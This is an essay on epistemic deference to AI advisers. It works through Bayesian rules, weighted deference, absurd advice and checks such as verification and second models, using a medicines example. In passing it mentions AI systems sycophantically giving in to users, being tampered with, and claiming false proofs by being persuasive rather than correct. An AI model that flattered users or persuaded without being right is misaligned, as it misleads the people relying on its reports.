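Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, describes complete deference as treating the adviser as an expert, using the example of a weather forecaster. If all I know is that the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.6, mine should be 0.6 too. Elga points out that I then defer both to her information and to her judgement of what it supports.

Ned Hall had separated these two kinds of expertise in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper on how credences should follow objective chances. A database expert deserves deference because she has more information than you, and an analyst expert because she is better at judging how one claim bears on another. A pharmacist's computer that stores every reported interaction is close to a pure database expert. An AI that reads the man's own leaflets and reasons about them better than he does is an analyst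 expert.

Someone can be an excellent analyst and still lack a fact that you have. Elga imagines that the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.05, but I have been secretly seeding the clouds. I shouldn't adopt her 0.05, and I shouldn't ignore her either. I should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru, and he writes the two rules like this:

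- Expert: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H)
- Guru: P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P gives my credences, P′ gives the adviser's, and X is the information I have that the adviser lacks. The vertical bar means "given that".

For the man, X could be the rash his mother once got after taking both medicines. Suppose the AI's credence that they are safe together is 0.95, and a rash is four times as likely if they aren't. The guru rule divides the odds by 4, from 19 to 1 to 4.75 to 1, which gives him a credence of about 0.83. The rule is hard to apply because the 4 has to be the AI's figure, not his. If rashes are common in people who take either medicine alone, the right figure might be 1.5, which would give him a credence of about 0.93.

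He can avoid this difficulty by telling the AI about the rash and asking again. He should leave out the conclusion he drew from it, in case the AI has learned to give in to users.

We could also let X include the fact that someone who is right 70% of the time concluded that the medicines are safe. The guru rule then gives the same result as the calculation at the start of this section. Elga's rule for advisers who deserve only partial deference also gives that result. He says that when you discover a disagreement, your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have had before thinking the question through, supposing that you would disagree in circumstances like these. Before he opened the leaflets, the man should have expected to be right in about 11% of his disagreements with the AI. So once they disagree, his credence that he is right should be about 0.11.

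The circumstances can include how sure each party feels, how tired they are and whether one of them finds the other's answer absurd. They can't include the detailed reasoning that led you to your answer, because then you would be using that reasoning to decide whether to trust it. The man can therefore use his disagreement without going back to the leaflets.

Elga defends his rule with an argument about equals. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races, but whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough races, you will be sure that you are the better judge, although nobody has told you who won any of them. Elga thinks this is absurd, and adds that a similar argument shows that you shouldn't give yourself too little weight.

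The second half of that argument counts against preemption in the running example. Suppose the man keeps his credence in the AI's answers at 0.95 throughout. He will expect to be right on 646 of the 680 questions where they agree (95%) and on 16 of the 320 where they disagree (5%), for a total of 662, although he knows that he gets 700 right. He would therefore underestimate his own accuracy without having checked a single answer. In his forgetful sister's case, the same calculation gives 700, which is the correct total.

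### Uncertainty about the adviser

Sofia Bokros, whose model Lange cites, asks which response to an authority gives the most accurate credences. She assumes that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, and she defines an authority as someone whose credence you expect to be more accurate than yours on the claim in question. Given these assumptions, she thinks the track record argument mostly succeeds. Lackey and Keren assume the layperson can spot the authority's mistakes, but Bokros replies that the authority then wouldn't be an authority on those claims. She makes an exception when the layperson has evidence that the authority lacks, and in that case she accepts Elga's guru rule.

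But people are rarely certain who the better judge is. For these cases Bokros proposes weighted deference:

S\*(p) = A(p) × S\*(qA(p)) + S(p) × S\*(¬qA(p))

S(p) is your own earlier credence in the claim p, A(p) is the adviser's, and S\*(p) is the credence you should end up with. S\*(qA(p)) is how sure you are that the adviser is the better judge of p, and S\*(¬qA(p)) is how sure you are that it isn't. So if the man is 90% sure that the AI is the better judge, he should give its credence nine times the weight of his own. If they disagree, and the AI's credence in its answer is 0.95 while his is 0.3, his new credence in that answer should be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.885.

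If he is certain that the AI is the better judge, the formula gives his own credence no weight, so he defers completely. Bokros concludes that preemption is correct only when you are certain of the other's authority, and that the total evidence view is correct in the great majority of cases. She adds that your own opinion will usually make almost no difference when you consult an expert, because you should be nearly certain that the expert is the better judge.

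The running example is a counterexample to the claim about certainty. The man knows both records, so he is certain that the AI is the better judge. Under weighted deference, he should therefore stay at 0.95, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.0475. But he would lower that score to 0.0458 by moving to 0.978 when his own opinion agrees with the AI's and to 0.891 when it doesn't. Only accuracy matters in Bokros's model, so by her own standard he should move.

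Bokros argues against this. If a layperson could rationally become surer than the authority because they agree, then the layperson would have the more accurate credence, and the authority should adopt it. She thinks that would be unwarranted when the authority has already considered the layperson's evidence. It doesn't seem unwarranted here, because the man's credence is more accurate only because he has both opinions and the AI has just its own. If the AI were told that someone who is right 70% of the time had independently reached the same answer, its credence should rise to 0.978 as well.

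In her notes, she allows for cases in which a layperson's agreement reassures an authority that it hasn't made a mistake. She also considers Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes how agreement between fallible judges strengthens the evidence for an answer to a yes-or-no question. She replies that an expert has probably already taken informed majority opinion into account, so one more layperson adds almost nothing. That could be true of an AI that has learned from what thousands of people wrote about these medicines. But then the man's opinion adds nothing because the AI's answer already reflects whatever evidence his opinion provides, not because he is certain about who is the better judge.

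You don't have to be certain that the AI is reliable to leave your own opinion out, either. In the example of the sister who misremembers the AI's answers, suppose there is one chance in ten that the AI is no better than a coin toss on medicines like these. The man's credence in its answer should then be 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.905, which is lower than the AI's own 0.95 because he doesn't fully trust it. His sister's recollection shouldn't change his credence, because it carries no information beyond the AI's answer. Weighted deference would put him at about 0.92 if she remembers the same answer and 0.89 if she remembers the other one.

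Another problem is that a weighted average can never be higher than both of the credences that go into it. Suppose again that the man's errors are independent of the AI's, and that after comparing answers he is 90% sure that the AI is right 95% of the time. If it isn't, he thinks it is right only 70% of the time, as he is. The table compares the two methods.

| | Weighted deference | Bayes' rule |
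|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| They disagree | 0.885 | 0.852 |

Weighted deference makes him less sure than the AI when they agree, and it moves him too little when they disagree.

Averaging has a more general problem, which the blog post *How to serve two epistemic masters* explains with two weather forecasters. Dmitri Gallow proved that you can't coherently combine three policies unless you are sure the forecasters will never differ. The policies are to adopt the first one's credence if you hear only hers, to adopt the second one's if you hear only his, and to split the difference if you hear both and they differ. Suppose the first forecaster gives the lowest figure that either of them might give. The second can only match it or go higher, so you would expect splitting the difference to raise your credence. But then your credence should already be above the first forecaster's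 figure, which means you aren't deferring to her.

In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, an abstract for the Innsbruck workshop, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz announce a related conclusion about Grundmann's approach. They add assumptions from reliabilism, which judges beliefs by how reliably people form them, and argue that preemption is then false. In the running example, that result follows if the man's errors and the AI's are independent, but not if the man's answer adds no information once we know the AI's.

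### Handing over the decision

All these rules tell you what to believe once you know the adviser's opinion. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, instead define deference in terms of decisions, so that you defer to someone if you would rather have any decision made with their credences than with your own. They developed this definition mainly for advisers who doubt their own expertise, whose credences nobody can match exactly without contradiction.

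They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Under this condition, if you learn that the adviser's estimate of any quantity is at least some figure, your own estimate must be at least that figure too. The preference is also equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting the adviser to have a better Brier score than yours isn't enough, because you could still have reason not to let them decide for you.

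You can trust an adviser in this way on one question without matching her credence. *local trust*, a blog post based mostly on the paper, gives the example of Alice, who forecasts rain with a credence of 1, 0.75, 0.25 or 0. Before you hear her forecast, your credence is 0.4. If you learned only that hers was at least 0.75, yours would become 0.75. But if you learned that hers was exactly 0.75, yours would become 0.7, because she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would rather let her bet for you than bet on your own 0.4, but you would do better still to hear her forecast and use 0.7 when it is 0.75. The post concludes that you can add something even to a judge who is better than you. But if you would match her credence whatever it was, her forecast would screen off your view and you would have nothing to add.

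To apply this test to the man with the leaflets, suppose he has to decide whether his mother should stop one of her two medicines. Stopping one gains one point if the medicines are unsafe together and loses 12 if they are safe, because she needs both. Continuing both scores zero. Stopping one is therefore worthwhile only if the credence that they are unsafe together is above about 0.92. The AI would choose to stop one whenever its answer was "unsafe", since its credence would then be 0.95.

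Before he opens the leaflets, the man should let the AI decide. It has a 47.5% chance of answering "unsafe" correctly and a 2.5% chance of answering "unsafe" mistakenly, so the expected score is 0.475 − 12 × 0.025 = 0.175. If he decided without it, he would continue both medicines and score 0.

Once he has read the leaflets and concluded that the medicines are safe, those chances become 28.5% and 3.5%. Letting the AI decide now has an expected score of 0.285 − 12 × 0.035, or −0.135, so he should decide for himself and continue both medicines, even though he still expects the AI to have a far better Brier score than he does. If the penalty for stopping a medicine unnecessarily were five points instead of 12, he should still let the AI decide.

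## Deciding what to do when the answer seems plainly false

In the running example, the man should never override the AI just because they disagree. But his 70% accuracy is an average. He is almost never wrong about some things, such as whether a person can eat a bucketful of tablets, and an AI's answer could conflict with something he is equally sure of.

The standard example comes from Zagzebski's 2012 book. A doctor whose advice has always been good tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Almost everyone thinks you should refuse, but a preemptionist has difficulty explaining why you are entitled to refuse. The advice seems absurd mostly because of what you know about medicine, such as how many pills people normally take. If the doctor's judgement replaces your own reasons, you seem to have no grounds left for rejecting the advice.

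Lackey counts this against preemption. In a passage that Grundmann quotes, she also asks how an authority's testimony could even "strike one as crazy" once it has replaced all your other reasons. Grundmann answers this well by pointing out that preempted reasons don't vanish. They can still make the advice seem false, just as two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. He calls a judgement outrageous for someone if it gives them a strong impression that it is false, whether or not they should reject it.

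### Withdrawing the doctor's authority

Zagzebski replies that "the judgment that someone is an authority can be withdrawn". You are surer that nobody should take so many pills than that this doctor is a good guide to your health. When the two beliefs conflict, you give up the one about the doctor, and then nothing preempts your own reasons. Jäger allows for this by making authority relative to a time, so a doctor can be an authority for you on Monday but not on Tuesday.

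You can also withdraw an adviser's authority on a single question. Zagzebski discusses church members who conclude, after careful reflection, that their church is no more likely than they are to be right about a particular teaching. She accepts that they may withdraw its authority on that teaching, but warns that doing so very often will weaken their belief that the church is more reliable in general. The same applies to an AI. If you are confident that one in ten of its answers is plainly false, you can't also believe that it is right 95% of the time.

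Grundmann objects that Zagzebski is using reasons she has already given up. If your medical reasons can still count against the doctor when they seem strong enough, the doctor's judgement only outweighed them instead of replacing them. He thinks they should have no more weight than the widgets' red appearance has once you know they are under a red lamp.

He is right that Zagzebski can't have it both ways, since on her version an authority replaces all your reasons relevant to the belief. But the comparison with the lamp is weak. The widgets would look just as red whether the foreman was honest or lying, so their colour isn't evidence of his honesty. A doctor in good health almost never prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, while one who is drunk, confused or joking might. The advice is therefore evidence about her state, and you need to know a little medicine to see that.

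### Reasons from outside the doctor's domain

Grundmann's own reply is that preemption applies only to domain-specific reasons, so you may still reject the advice for reasons from outside the doctor's field. You would probably have heard of such prescriptions if doctors ever wrote them, so you can infer that other doctors disagree with yours. Grundmann lets you use what other experts think.

Grundmann describes other reasons of this sort. If a doctor looks at your brain scan and says you aren't in pain, you can reject that because you feel the pain and she doesn't. If a physicist's book contradicts itself, you can object on logical grounds, unless the physicist is also the better logician. If a weather forecaster predicts it will rain potatoes, you can reject the forecast using what you know about how wind lifts things. And if a psychologist tells you there are no experts in psychology, you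 can't believe it on her authority, because believing it would remove your reason to trust her.

Grundmann tests the reply on eight outrageous judgements and finds outside reasons for rejecting six. The other two are variants in which the listener lives in an isolated community. In one, a patient cannot find out what other doctors prescribe. In the other, a pastor tells a woman that women are morally inferior to men, and nobody she can consult disagrees. Grundmann accepts that the patient should believe the doctor and the woman should believe the pastor. He says these would be examples of rational beliefs that are false. He also considers saying that the patient needs a second opinion because his life is at stake, but notes that this would also apply to an ordinary prescription.

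The patient has a better reason to reject the prescription than Grundmann allows. Four thousand pills an hour is 96,000 a day. If each weighs half a gram, he can work out that he would have to swallow 48 kilograms of pills a day, taking more than one a second, day and night. But the problem returns if the doctor prescribes 200 pills once a day, which a determined person could swallow. It is hard to accept Grundmann's view that the isolated patient should believe this too, even though the patient has seen what far smaller overdoses do to people. Jäger makes the same point about whole communities, whose authorities may be badly wrong and still be consistent, face no rivals and contradict no other discipline.

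You also have fewer outside reasons when the adviser is an AI. A doctor is usually no better than you at logic and knows less physics than a physicist, but a general-purpose AI may be better than you at medicine, logic and physics, and may know more than you about what experts in each field think. Your remaining outside reasons would come from your own experience, other advisers, and facts that nobody has told the AI.

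Even a very good adviser is no better than you on some questions. Suppose a calculator displays "2+2=5". Grundmann suggests that we might regard a calculator as an expert on hard sums but not on sums this easy. Jäger criticises a similar idea from Constantin and Grundmann, that a claim leaves an expert's domain once a layperson can judge it by an equally good method, such as looking up to see a comet. Jäger objects that an astronomer who predicted the comet would then lose her authority even when people looked up and saw that she was right. That seems less odd if authority is relative to a question. People who can see the comet don't need her word that it is there, but they have more reason than before to believe her next prediction.

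### Reading the duty to defer as a conditional

Bokros defends deference by reading the rule as a requirement to make a conditional true: if you think an adviser is a better judge of a claim than you are, you defer to the adviser on it. You can comply with "if you drive, wear a seat belt" by wearing one or by not driving. Similarly, you can comply with Bokros's rule by believing the adviser or by no longer regarding the adviser as the better judge.

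On the alternative view, once you have judged someone to be the better judge, you must defer to them, however you reached that judgment. Bokros points out that this view, unlike her reading, would require you to believe someone you trusted only because of their charm, or because you were on drugs at the time.

But the conditional doesn't settle whether to defer or to revise your view of the adviser. A patient who dislikes a diagnosis could always decide that the doctor is no good. Bokros recognises this problem and tentatively suggests that you should revise your view if, before hearing the advice, it was more likely that you had misjudged the adviser than that the claim was true. Suppose you are 99% sure that the doctor is the better judge and 99.9999% sure that you shouldn't take 4,000 pills. If she tells you to take them, you should stop deferring, because the chance that you had misjudged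 her was 1% and the chance that you should take the pills was only one in a million.

On this account, your reasons about pills may count against the doctor, but not directly against her claim. Grundmann forbids using them against the doctor. Bokros also accepts that your credence then rests indirectly on all your evidence, so she preserves the duty to defer by letting your own reasons help decide when it applies.

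Bokros's test also goes wrong in simple cases. Suppose an AI reads out the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets. You believe it is right 99% of the time, but you think there is a 1% chance that you have misjudged it and it picks numbers at random. Whatever number it gives, the chance beforehand that this ticket would win was one in a million, far less than 1%, so by her test you should stop deferring every time. But the test leaves out how likely the adviser would be to make this particular claim if it were false. Here that is very unlikely, because a mistaken AI could have given any of the other wrong numbers, so you should be about 98% sure that the number is correct.

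### Calculating with an absurd answer

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct, and its errors are independent of yours. When it endorses a claim, the odds that the claim is true go up by a factor of 99. If you were rightly 99.9999% sure that the claim was false, its chance of being true rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000, so you should still reject it. But if claims that seem plainly false to you are false only 99% of the time, the AI's endorsement raises the chance that this one is true from 1% to 50%.

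So a lot depends on the word "rightly". To show from your record alone that you are wrong about such things less than once in a million times, you would need about three million obvious judgements without a mistake. Nobody keeps such a record, and what seems obvious can be badly wrong. Grundmann gives the example of a game show with a car behind one of three doors. You pick a door, and the host opens another with no car behind it and offers to let you switch. Switching wins two times in three, because your first choice is wrong that often, and when it is, the host has removed the only other wrong door. Yet in studies, about 85% of people don't switch, because the two remaining doors seem equally good. Similarly, if you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator, it would hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, although most people expect almost no gap.

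These puzzles are famous because they fool people, so they aren't a fair sample of what seems obvious. But Grundmann also thinks we have a bias against experts in particular. They often tell us things that are new and unintuitive, and we tend to feel that such things are false. He allows that this feeling may be a useful warning in ordinary life. You can be much surer about the 48 kilograms, because you can do the multiplication again.

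The AI's 1% error rate may also be the wrong figure to use. When a doctor who gets one prescription in 100 wrong makes a mistake, it is usually a slightly high dose or the second-best drug, and almost never an error of thousands of pills. If an AI rarely makes absurd mistakes, its endorsement of an absurd claim is much stronger evidence for the claim than its overall error rate suggests. The table gives the credence you should have in the claim after the AI endorses it, assuming the AI endorses 99% of true claims.

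| How sure you rightly were that the claim was false | AI endorses 1 in 100 false claims like it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The odds are about even when two rates match: how often claims that seem this false to you turn out to be true, and how often the AI endorses such claims when they are false. (Even odds that 4,000 pills would help you are, of course, no reason to take them.)

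However, an AI may make absurd mistakes more often than it seems to, because it may be faulty or somebody may have tampered with it. Suppose the chance of this is one in 100, and that the AI would then give the absurd answer one time in ten, whether or not it was true. If the AI is working properly and the answer is false, it gives that answer only once in a million times. Overall, it gives the false answer about once in 1,000 times, almost always because of a fault. If you were rightly 99.9999% sure that the claim was false, your credence in it should now be about one in 1,000, and you should be more than 99% sure that the AI is faulty. That supports Zagzebski's advice to withdraw authority, and it is a reason to distrust the AI's sensible answers that day too. But if you could rule out a fault, your credence in the absurd claim should rise to about one in two.

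### An answer that mathematicians did not expect

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number is at most *n* to the power 1 + *x*, where *x* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, in which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that this amount can be 0.014.

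Most specialists had expected the opposite. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof and recorded their reactions, and the introduction by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, puts it cautiously: "perhaps most experts believed the conjecture". Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, had thought about the problem a little, but it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. He had reasoned that the conjecture implied another one, about how many different distances a set of points must have. Since mathematicians had now proved that one, he expected them to prove this one eventually. Thomas Bloom thinks that most people who worked on the problem were trying to prove the conjecture, partly because Erdős always believed it. (Erdős did offer $500 for either a proof or a disproof.)

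They also had some real evidence. OpenAI mentions results showing that the conjecture holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and failed. Sawin explains why the natural approach was discouraging. Erdős's grid corresponds to a particular number system, and replacing that system with another fixed one gives the same count, so nothing suggested that the choice mattered. The AI instead used a sequence of increasingly complicated systems.

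This was a strong expectation, but nobody had grounds for being 99.9999% sure. Suppose a mathematician was 95% sure the conjecture was true, and that AI systems offer disproofs of one in ten false conjectures and, mistakenly, of one in twenty true ones. Hearing that an AI had a disproof should have raised her probability that the conjecture was false from 5% to about 10%. She would still have expected the disproof to contain a mistake, but it would have been well worth reading. Melanie Matchett Wood, writing in Alon and colleagues, warns that AI systems have often claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong, and that it will often be easier for them to convince people than to find a correct argument.

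The mathematicians could check the proof, so they didn't have to choose between their expectation and the AI's record. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to look at it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. The case is good evidence that a shared expert expectation can be wrong, but much weaker evidence that surprising AI answers are usually right, since we hear about this one because it passed checking.

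### What to do, in order

Someone who gets an answer that seems plainly false should first check that they have understood it. When Gowers heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his view of what AI could do, and learned only the next morning that the model had disproved it. If an AI tells the man with the leaflets to give his mother 40 of something, it may mean 40 milligrams, which could be a single tablet.

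He should also look for a fault or misuse. He can ask again in a new conversation, check what he typed, and consider whether somebody has tampered with the AI or would profit from the answer. It makes sense to do this early, because the explanation is often simple and ruling out a fault can change his credence a lot.

If the answer still stands, he should look for reasons that don't depend on his own view of the medicine. He can do the arithmetic or ask what other good advisers think. A second AI's agreement could be especially informative, because two systems with independent errors would rarely make the same bizarre mistake. Researchers did something similar after the unit distance result. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an AI system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and without internet access, that worked on the same problem and independently reached the central idea of the disproof.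 A preemptionist can accept all these reasons.

If they don't settle the matter, he should suspend judgement or find a check that could show whether he or the AI is wrong before he acts on his own answer. He can refuse to give his mother 40 tablets while suspending judgement about whether they would help her. If the pharmacy is shut and the AI still recommends 40 tablets tonight, he should keep them in the box and ring an emergency doctor.

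## Choosing checks that add information

The man with the leaflets could check the AI's answer by reading the leaflets again, asking the AI whether it is sure, asking a different AI or ringing a pharmacist. Any of these might make him feel more confident. But some of them would probably have the same result whether the AI was right or wrong, so he couldn't use them to find out which it was.

A check adds information only if its result depends on whether the AI is right, given what the AI has already said. Suppose a man has the AI's answer and asks his sister what she remembers of it. Her memory is right 70% of the time, but it is linked to the truth only through the answer he already has, so he learns nothing new from it.

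To apply the test, he can ask how likely a result would be if the AI were right, and how likely it would be if the AI were wrong. Suppose the AI replies "Yes, I'm sure" 98% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Hearing this reply should leave his credence in its answer at 0.95. If it gave that reply after 98% of its right answers but only half of its wrong ones, his credence should rise to about 0.97.

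### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before you decide never lowers your expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. (Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had both found similar arguments by 1931.)

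Suppose the AI's answer is that the medicines are safe together, and the man's credence that they are is 0.95. If he gives his mother both, he gains one point if they are safe and loses 30 if they aren't. His expected score is 0.95 − 30 × 0.05, or −0.55, so he should hold one back and score 0. Now suppose he can first ring a pharmacist without losing any points. She is right 90% of the time, and her errors are independent of the AI's. There is an 85.5% chance that the medicines are safe and she agrees, and a 0.5% chance that they are unsafe and she calls them safe. If he gives both medicines only when she calls them safe, his expected score is 0.855 − 30 × 0.005, or 0.705.

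The proof generalises this example. Without the call, he has to pick one act to cover every case. If he calls first, he can pick the best act for each thing the pharmacist might say. He could also ignore her and do what he would have done anyway, so he can't expect to do worse. In symbols:

max_a Σ_e P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ_e P(e) × max_a EU(a | e)

Here a is an act, e is a possible result of the check, P(e) is the probability of that result, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the act given that result. The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result. So if the man would hold back one medicine whatever the pharmacist said, the call has no value for this decision.

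Good believed his theorem also covered evidence people already have. Torsell reports that he compared such evidence to a written record and treated consulting the record as one more observation. The man's own reading is such a record. If remembering his conclusion has no downside, he can't expect to lose by taking it into account. This supports the total evidence view, but only modestly, because the gain is zero whenever the AI's answer screens off his own.

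The theorem also applies only to free evidence. Ahmed and Salow note in *Don't Look Now* that evidence is free only if getting it costs no money, takes no time and means missing no other opportunities. Sometimes learning the information itself makes an option worse. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would spoil the novel by finding out who the villain is.

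Schwarz also points out that the proof assumes you will respond rationally to what you learn. Suppose ringing a pharmacist reassures the man so much that he gives his mother both medicines whatever the pharmacist says. His expected score is then −0.55, compared with 0 if he had never rung. Ahmed and Salow mention several other faults that make the theorem fail, including wishful thinking, obstinacy and taking a signal at face value.

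They also describe a free observation that could mislead even a careful person. A clock has one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, and you can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, you can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you would bet that the position is even and lose. At any even position, you would bet on odd and lose for the same reason. This example depends on a disputed view about what evidence a glance gives you, and it is hard to think of a check on an AI that would work this way. Cost and misuse are much more common problems.

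### How the checks compare

The table applies the test to an AI that is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The second column gives the assumptions behind each row. The rows are ranked by how much each check would improve the user's expected Brier score, largest first.

| Check | Assumption | Credence if the result supports the AI | Credence if it counts against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
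| Verify a calculation or counterexample | You misjudge it once in 1,000 times | 0.9999 | 0.02 |
| Test a prediction | It comes true 90% of the time if the AI is right and 10% if it is wrong | 0.994 | 0.68 |
| Ask another AI that is right 95% of the time | It repeats 60% of the first AI's mistakes | 0.969 | 0.50 |
| Repeat the reasoning yourself | You are right 70% of the time, with independent errors | 0.978 | 0.89 |
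| Ask the same AI if it is sure | It replies the same way whether it is right or wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Different assumptions could change the order. A vague prediction is a worse check than a good second AI, and repeating the reasoning is worthless if you tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Reading the leaflets a second time would help the man less than the first reading did, because he will probably repeat any mistake he made. He should write down his conclusion before he asks the AI, so that its answer doesn't influence his reading.

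Telling the AI a fact it lacked doesn't fit in the table, because the AI then answers a different question. It may be the most useful thing a person can do, but only if there is such a fact.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map doesn't send two points very close together to the same place. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map, between spaces of the same dimension, never sends two points to the same place, however far apart. Mathematicians had tried to settle it for decades.

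In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found using Anthropic's model Claude Fable. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the map as three formulas in three variables. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
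- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

Anyone can check part of this by hand. In variables x, y and z, the third formula is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At the second point it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is 0, as it should be. The other two formulas take a little longer and the determinant takes some algebra, but Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification".

Finding the map was much harder. A determinant like this one can have up to 1,329 terms besides the constant, and they all have to cancel. But a general polynomial of the same degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

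Suppose a mathematician gives the AI's claimed counterexample a 10% chance of being right. She works through the algebra herself, a check that would pass a false counterexample once in 1,000 times. If the counterexample passes, her confidence in it should rise to about 99%. She could then have a computer repeat the check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) did this with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

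A preemptionist has no reason to object to this check, because the mathematician can judge whether 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 is 0 as well as the AI can, even though the AI was far better at finding the map. Verification requires someone who can do the algebra, which may become a problem if people stop practising. It also establishes only what the person has checked. This map refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions, but Tao notes that the two-dimensional case remained open.

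If the AI's answer is that the man's medicines are unsafe together, he may be able to verify it quickly. There may be a published report of the interaction, so he can ask for the reference and check whether it exists and describes the same two drugs. If the answer is that they are safe, he may not be able to verify it at all, because no single reference can rule out every way the medicines might do harm.

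### Testing a prediction

An answer that nobody can verify directly may still imply something the user can observe. Suppose the man's mother has dizzy spells, and the AI says that one of her medicines is causing them by lowering her blood pressure when she stands up. He can measure her blood pressure while she sits and again after she stands. If a marked drop would appear 90% of the time when the AI was right and 10% of the time when it was wrong, seeing one should raise his credence in the answer from 0.95 to 0.994. If there is no marked drop, his credence should fall to about 0.68. He should still think the AI is probably right, but he has good reason to ask a doctor what else might be causing the dizziness.

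A simpler test would be to stop the medicine on a doctor's advice and see whether she feels better after a week, but this would add little information because many dizzy spells go away by themselves. If she would feel better 80% of the time when the AI was right and 70% when it was wrong, her recovery should raise his credence only to about 0.956. The blood pressure test is better because its result would be unlikely if the AI was wrong.

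He should decide what would count against the AI before he takes the measurement. Otherwise he may see a small drop and decide that the AI had predicted it.

### Asking another model

A second AI is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this for GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, models from three different companies. The task was to choose the better of two responses, which is much like answering a yes-or-no question. On one set of examples, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors had no tendency to coincide and 1 means the models always went wrong together. The models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By one statistical measure, the three provided as much information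 as 1.4 independent judges.

Suppose two models are each right 92% of the time and their errors have that correlation. On 1,000 questions, both will be wrong about 48 times, compared with about six if their errors were independent. When they agree, they will be right about 95% of the time, compared with more than 99% if their errors were independent.

When the two models disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a user's credence in the first model's answer should fall from 0.92 to 0.5. The same would be true if their errors were independent, but models with shared errors disagree less often. The second model would disagree with only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 92% with independent errors.

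The man's agreement with the first model may be stronger evidence for its answer than a second model's agreement. If he is right 70% of the time and his errors are independent of the first model's, his agreement should raise his credence in its answer from 0.92 to 0.964, while the second model's agreement should raise it only to 0.949. The second model is still the better check overall, because its disagreement is much more informative than his. But even when two leading AI systems agree, a person's own opinion may add information.

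Hossain and colleagues found something similar when they compared the leading models with much weaker ones that anyone can download. The weaker models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five weak models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models from different companies scored 93.3% without any weak models. A majority vote gives a poor judge the same weight as a good one, so it loses some of the benefit of having different judges.

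*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found many shared errors in an earlier comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong options at random, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

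*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure for legal questions, where on average 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it.

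*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more encouraging results for panels of models from different developers, where each model solved a problem once without seeing the others' work. Across seven benchmarks, the panels identified correct answers better than repeated attempts by a single model did, by up to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. This doesn't contradict the legal result, because a panel can beat repeated attempts by one model and still lose to the best model available. The kind of question also matters. Two models that make different mistakes in a long calculation will rarely reach the same wrong number, but a multiple-choice question may have one wrong option that both choose.

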